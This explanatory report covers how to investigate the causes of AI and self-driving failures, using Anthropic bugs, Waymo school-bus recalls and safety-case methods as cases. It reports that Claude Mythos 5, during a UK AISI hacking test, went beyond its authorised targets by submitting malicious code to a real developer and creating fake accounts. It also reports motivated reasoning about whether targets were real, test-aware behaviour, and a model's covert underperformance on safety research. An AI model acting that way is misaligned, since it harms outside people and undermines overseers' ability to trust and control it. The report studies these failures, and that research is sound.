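Anthropic repaired the three bugs separately. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the reversal of the misconfiguration to 2 September. On 4 September, Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the change behind the compiler error for Haiku 3.5. It did not reverse that change for an older model, Claude Opus 3, until 12 September, the day Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), first listed Opus 3 as affected. The routing fix reached Google's and Amazon's cloud services later still. An investigator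 who checked only Haiku 3.5 could have declared the compiler error solved while it was still affecting Opus 3.

These causes are better established than OpenAI's, because each was a specific piece of software or configuration that engineers could change without changing the model. Users had a rival explanation, that Anthropic was deliberately lowering quality when demand was high, which the company denied ever doing. Finding three bugs makes that explanation unnecessary but doesn't disprove it, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word on this point.

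### An attack during a safety test

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer during a test of its hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The model instead submitted malicious code to the developer's public project and created fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

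Some of the causes were in the test setup. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI deliberately enabled internet access and that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Under those conditions, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to Cyber Daily, AISI believes that a configuration mistake left the tasks with no apparent solution and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Internet access was a but-for cause, since the model couldn't have reached the developer without it.

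These conditions don't explain why the model took the opportunity. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation with counterfactual reruns in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

In a long task, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary so that it doesn't run out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and used it as follows:

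1. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones.
2. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications. One stated that the developer was outside the authorised targets, and another that the attack would affect real people.
3. In some runs, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of its commands, so nothing reached the internet.
4. In others, they asked the model directly whether the attack was within scope and whether it would harm anyone.

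With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked as often as before. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues added the clarifications in random sets rather than one at a time, which would have made it harder to tell which clarifications mattered if the attacks had stopped. But the attacks continued despite every clarification, so the lack of those facts was not a but-for cause of their continuing. This considerably weakens the explanation that the attacks were an honest mistake.

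The model was much less likely to continue when the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack and to undo what it had already done. It then continued in only three of 25 runs, so the absence of such an order was a but-for cause in most of these replays. According to Cyber Daily, it had not previously been clear to AISI that models trained to behave well needed such explicit instructions.

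Each replay began with the attack already planned and partly under way, so the replays show only what would have stopped Mythos 5 from continuing. A clarification that failed to stop the attack at that point might have worked several hours earlier.

### Did the model's mistaken belief cause the attack?

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the developer as simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the developer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

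The timing also suggests that the attack partly caused the belief. The researchers questioned the model after every turn of the 25 runs with all the clarifications. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the developer was simulated, even though the results of its commands rarely supported this. Another Claude model, Opus 5, reviewed those results for evidence of a link between the developer and the test. It found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six and evidence for a link in one.

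Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the model's conclusions seemed to depend on what would let it complete the task. An investigator who read only the original log could easily have recorded the mistaken belief as the root cause.

The evidence comes largely from the models' reasoning and answers, which may not reflect how they chose their actions. The results also depended on how the questions were worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

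They suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching conclusions that helped it finish tasks, whether or not those conclusions were true. But they describe their evidence as relatively indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

Anthropic was also critical of the model's behaviour, which it described as severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. However, the two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested.

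AISI found that, across 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Because the models differ in both their training and their awareness of tests, Järviniemi and colleagues would not confidently credit training with the improvement.

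In other cases, the test instructions were false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning in one incident was biased towards treating its targets as simulated, and found similar problems with other Claude models in other incidents. The false instruction and the bias could have been joint causes, and replaying the tests with a corrected instruction would help show whether the bias alone was enough.

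### Failures that belong to a team

Changing instructions can also test explanations that involve several models. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. They traced much of the gap on software and consulting tasks to diffusion of responsibility, as agents in teams did less checking and were more likely to ignore or deflect problems.

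The interventions that worked support this explanation. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, which suggests that a lack of communication was not the agents' main difficulty. The two successful interventions might also have worked partly by reminding the agents about safety. Giving every agent the same reminder without putting anyone in charge would separate the effect of the reminder from that of assigning responsibility.

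Automated tools that search a log for one responsible agent are poorly suited to failures that several agents cause together. If five agents each notice a problem and leave it to the others, any one of them could have prevented the harm, and no single step in the log contains the whole error.

### Replaying a prompt and rerunning training

An investigator can test a suspected cause in the prompt by editing the prompt and rerunning the same model. The answers vary by chance, so each version needs several runs, but each run takes little enough compute that investigators can do many. AISI ran 2,250 continuations of the July incident across ten models. Testing every combination of edits can still take too many runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues randomly sampled the 65,536 combinations that their 16 optional clarifications allowed.

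To test whether a change in training contributed to a failure, developers have to retrain the model without it. With ten suspected changes, leaving out one at a time takes ten extra training runs, and testing every combination takes 1,024 runs in total. Training is also partly random, so a small difference between two models might not come from the change. Even ten runs may be too expensive for a large model, and developers rarely test every combination.

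Leaving out one change at a time is still the best first step because it applies the but-for test to the update that failed. In the invented sycophancy example, this would identify all three causes if each change added 1.2 points. If each added 1.6 points, leaving out any one change would not prevent the failure, so engineers would have to leave out two at a time. Testing each change alone, as OpenAI does before combining them, would make every change look harmless in both cases.

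Developers could also run the comparison on smaller models, which cost less to train, though changes that interact in a small model might not interact in a large one.

Another shortcut is to give the same prompts to a model's saved checkpoints, which are copies from successive points in its training, and see when the behaviour first appears or grows. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research had grown during reinforcement learning, but it did not find the exact cause.

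A checkpoint reflects everything the model has learned up to that point, so if two reward signals were active throughout the same stage, comparing checkpoints can't separate their effects. Experiments on activations might identify what the model learned, but not which signal caused it.

Outside investigators can usually rerun a model's prompts but not its training. AISI showed that giving Mythos 5 more information barely affected its behaviour, and that a direct order usually stopped the behaviour. Testing whether a particular reward had produced the behaviour would require Anthropic's training data and methods, and probably another training run.

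## How should a finding about causes change a safety case?

Finding the causes of a failure helps only if someone then changes the system or the reasons for trusting it. The developer of a self-driving car sets out those reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A crash investigation can show that one step in the argument was wrong, and the argument may rely on the same step for many other situations where nothing has gone wrong yet.

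### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a safety case as a hierarchy of claims, arguments and evidence. The main claim might be that a car avoids pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Narrower claims support it, and evidence such as test results supports the narrower claims. The arguments explain why the evidence is enough. They usually rest on assumptions, for instance that the test streets resemble the streets where the car will drive.

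A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If a car brakes too late for a pedestrian in a test, the result rebuts the claim that the car always brakes in time. If engineers discover that no test included a mobility scooter, the gap undercuts the claim without showing that the car would hit one.

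*Defeater Cards* (2026) lists unforeseen interactions, incorrect assumptions and incomplete evidence as sources of defeaters. New defeaters also emerge during audits and maintenance, long after the developer writes the first version of the case. The developer has little incentive to look for them, because each one makes the system harder to approve. The *Taxonomy* quotes Rushby and colleagues' suggestion that searching systematically for plausible defeaters may counteract confirmation bias.

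### A safety case with one claim missing

The developer of the car in the scooter collision might have supported its main claim about pedestrians with one claim for each module.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Perception detects people near the road and labels 99% of them correctly | Tests on labelled recordings | The recordings include the kinds of people the car will meet |
| Prediction forecasts a pedestrian's path well enough for the car to stop | Tests on recorded crossings | The label is correct |
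| Planning stops the car in time, even if braking starts half a second late | Simulations with correct forecasts | The forecast is correct |

All three claims could be true and the car could still hit the man. The first claim allows a 1% error rate, and his label was one of the errors. The other two claims didn't apply, because the label and the forecast were wrong.

The safety argument failed because the perception and planning teams had each relied on the same spare distance to absorb their errors. The car would have stopped with about 3.5 metres to spare if it had braked on time, but the half-second delay used up about 5.5 metres. The delay had looked harmless in the planning tests because the forecasts in those tests were correct.

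The case needs a fourth claim, that the car still avoids the pedestrian when its modules make the errors that the other claims allow, including several at once. Engineers could support it with simulations that insert combinations of those errors. They would also have to count how often the errors coincide in recorded drives, since the errors may share a cause such as dusk.

### Revising the case after a collision

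After the scooter collision, investigators should write down the competing explanations and a test for each before they know which explanation the results support.

| Hypothesis | Test |
|---|---|
| The wrong label caused the wrong forecast | Correct only the label and see whether the forecast changes |
| The forecast would have been wrong with any label | Try several acceptable labels |
| An overloaded computer delayed the braking | Rerun the planner alone on its recorded input and time it |
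| Dusk contributed to both the label and the delay | Repeat the scene in daylight |

Several hypotheses about the causes of a failure could be true together. Any hypothesis that the tests don't rule out should stay in the safety case as an open defeater. Otherwise the developer may come to treat its preferred explanation as settled.

Investigators should next identify which part of the argument was false. In this example, the three module claims were true, but the collision disproves the missing claim about combinations. It also shows that the case wrongly assumed the software's list of labels covers everyone who uses the road. Investigators should then search the rest of the case for claims that depend on this assumption. Claims about turning across a pavement or about wheelchair users at bus stops might depend on it, even though they had nothing to do with this collision.

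Engineers could add the label, make the car slow down whenever a label is uncertain, or remove the braking delay. Any one of these repairs would probably have prevented the collision, so replaying the event can't show which is best.

Suppose the car brakes late in 1 of every 100 pedestrian encounters and makes a bad forecast in 3 of every 100, and the missing label causes one of those three bad forecasts. If the two kinds of error are independent and the car hits someone whenever they coincide, there will be 3 collisions in every 10,000 encounters. Adding the label would reduce that to 2, while removing the braking delay would reduce it to zero. A replay of the scooter collision would not reveal this difference, because either repair would prevent that collision.

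Removing the delay would leave the bad forecasts in place, and they could still cause a collision on a wet road, where the car needs more distance to stop. The Cruise recall left similar doubt because it corrected one of several errors.

A better test varies the event. Engineers could change the scooter's speed and angle, the light and the road surface, or replace the scooter with a wheelchair or a child on a skateboard. They should also restore the late braking in some runs, to check that the new label gives the car enough room to cope with it. Some drives should have nobody crossing, since a car that brakes for every uncertain label could cause rear-end collisions. It also helps to withhold some variations from the engineers who design the repair, because they could otherwise tune it to pass them.

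### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a particular design or set of tests. It calls for developers to attach safety performance indicators to their claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, such as the number of late brakings per 1,000 pedestrian encounters. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false even if nobody has been hurt. Developers must also update the case using incidents and other data from the road, and work out which parts of the case a change to the system affects. An indicator for late braking could have exposed the delay in the scooter example before it coincided with a wrong forecast.

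ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It calls for an assurance argument for the AI system and covers training and test data, monitoring after release, and reassessment when the developer changes the system.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published by University of York researchers in 2021, gives developers a pattern for arguing that a learned component meets its safety requirements. Its six stages run from defining the component's role to deploying it. In the last stage, developers test the component inside the wider system and record how it might still behave wrongly. AMLAS starts from safety requirements already assigned to the component at the system level, so a missing claim about how several components fail together has to come from the safety case for the whole vehicle.

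All three documents leave the developer to choose a method of causal analysis.

### The cause that Waymo gave for passing school buses

In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, explain how the company argues for safety. They treat approval for release as a prediction, in which confidence should continue to grow as evidence arrives from the road. A recall in December 2025 tested that approach.

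NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed close to children getting off a stopped school bus, and turned left around the bus.

Waymo explained the defect in its recall filing for 3,067 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software already included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, when a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

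On this account, the old feature and the new prediction method jointly caused the failure. The feature had not produced this behaviour before the release, and the new predictions would have done no harm here if the car had prioritized staying stopped. A reviewer checking separate claims about each module could easily have missed the problem, because the unsafe decision came from a planning feature that Waymo had not changed when it changed prediction.

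According to the filing, Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events, and on 30 October an internal Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The update reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a formal recall.

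After the update, the software no longer put getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. The update also included other, unspecified improvements around school buses. Waymo did not report correcting the new prediction method, so a car might still misjudge whether it was blocking another vehicle.

### Did the update work?

By 20 November, Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, had used cameras on its buses to count 19 violations by Waymo cars. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district complained that five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the repair, because some cars didn't receive the update until 17 November.

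That explanation doesn't account for later violations. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district car park for a four-hour test with seven buses. A district official told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best-documented case, from 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent Waymo's remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

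The car had stopped, and it moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer, so this was not obviously the defect that Waymo had recalled. The claim that the car stays stopped for a loading school bus depends on several narrower claims, and the recall filing identified a defect in only one of them.

| Narrower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Staying stopped takes priority over getting out of the way | Waymo changed this rule in November 2025 |
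| The software recognises a bus with active signals | On 12 January, the car asked a person |
| Remote staff answer correctly | On 12 January, the answer was wrong |
| A wrong answer can't make the car pass the bus | On 12 January, the car drove on after the wrong answer |

In its request of 3 December, NHTSA had already asked how the remote staff and the software decide whether a car may proceed past a stopped school bus.

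Other evidence also suggests more than one cause. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that it was also working on recognition. Waymo's recall filing linked 12 citations to the defect, fewer than the 19 violations the district had counted, though the two may have been counting different things. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any that occurred before the August release need a different explanation.

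The violations continued into the spring. Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* that investigators had added a 25 March incident to their inquiry. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation to assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that opening such an investigation is not a finding that the repair failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

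The update did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, but it may have made violations less frequent. For example, if there had been 20 violations in the nine weeks before the update and 25 in the 28 school weeks after it, most would have come after the update, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.9. A fair comparison would also need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA has asked Waymo for that number but has kept the company's incident count confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

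### When the repair is uncertain

Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that two of Waymo's fixes for this problem have failed, and asks how anyone should judge the next claim that a company has fixed something. He also questions why the cars kept driving during school runs. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had asked Waymo to keep them off the road at those times and that Waymo refused. Koopman thinks the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

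Restricting where or when a car drives is a useful repair because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause. Waymo did this for a different problem in 2026. It wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The two possible causes need different repairs. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software, which reduces the danger from either cause.

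*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Both recalls involved a car that put another goal ahead of staying out of a closed lane or staying stopped, which is a reason to search the safety case for other rules that a competing goal could override. The failure with police signals resembles the one with school buses, although the two could have different causes.

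### Why end-to-end systems make this harder

Waymo was able to name a prediction method and a planning feature. The developer of an end-to-end system could write similar claims about perception and prediction without evidence that either affects the driving. In a design like PARA-Drive's, the planner never receives the labels, so even if the network labels 99% of pedestrians correctly, that would give little support to the claim that the car avoids people.

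A regulator's questions become harder to answer for the same reason. NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions of how other road users would move. Where these didn't fully explain the car's behaviour, NHTSA also asked for anything else in perception or planning that had influenced the decision. An end-to-end system may have no record of what influenced its decision.

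Retraining can also invalidate earlier evidence. Engineers who replace one module in a modular system can keep most of their test results for the others, though Waymo's August release shows that they still have to retest how the modules work together. Retraining an end-to-end network can change all of its behaviour at once, so test results from the old version support the new one only on the assumption that the two behave alike. Koopman similarly argues that if the school-bus violations were new in autumn 2025, the miles Waymo had already driven came from different software and did not predict how its cars would behave around buses.

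Developers can repeat their driving tests after each retraining, but rare combinations of errors take a long time to appear. Suppose a combination causes a collision in 1 encounter in 10,000. The chance of seeing no collision in n independent encounters is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. A developer would need about 30,000 encounters without a collision to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and would have to repeat them for the next version. A simulator can supply that many quickly, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator's assumptions are about which errors occur together.

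### Can a good driving record replace an explanation?

Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that its vehicles have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. If that is right, a passenger or regulator might reasonably care more about that record than about why a car made a particular mistake. One reader replied to Koopman's essay that worse driving in a few rare situations could be worth accepting in exchange for many fewer deaths and injuries overall.

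A driving record also includes the effects of errors that nobody has thought to investigate. A causal analysis misses those errors, and its explanation of the others may be wrong. For a claim about the overall injury rate, a large record from the current software is better evidence than any account of how the software works.

But the record can't show that a particular repair worked, and it can hide a serious problem in a rare situation. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke the school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. The same fleet could still injure far fewer pedestrians overall than human drivers do, because cars meet stopped school buses on only a small part of their journeys and no child was hurt in the incidents behind the recall.

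An explanation also helps engineers decide what to test next. If Waymo's cars drove past buses because the software wrongly judged that they were in the way, engineers should test the cars with fire engines and trams as well. If the cars failed to recognise the flashing lights, engineers should test other makes of bus, in rain and in low sun.
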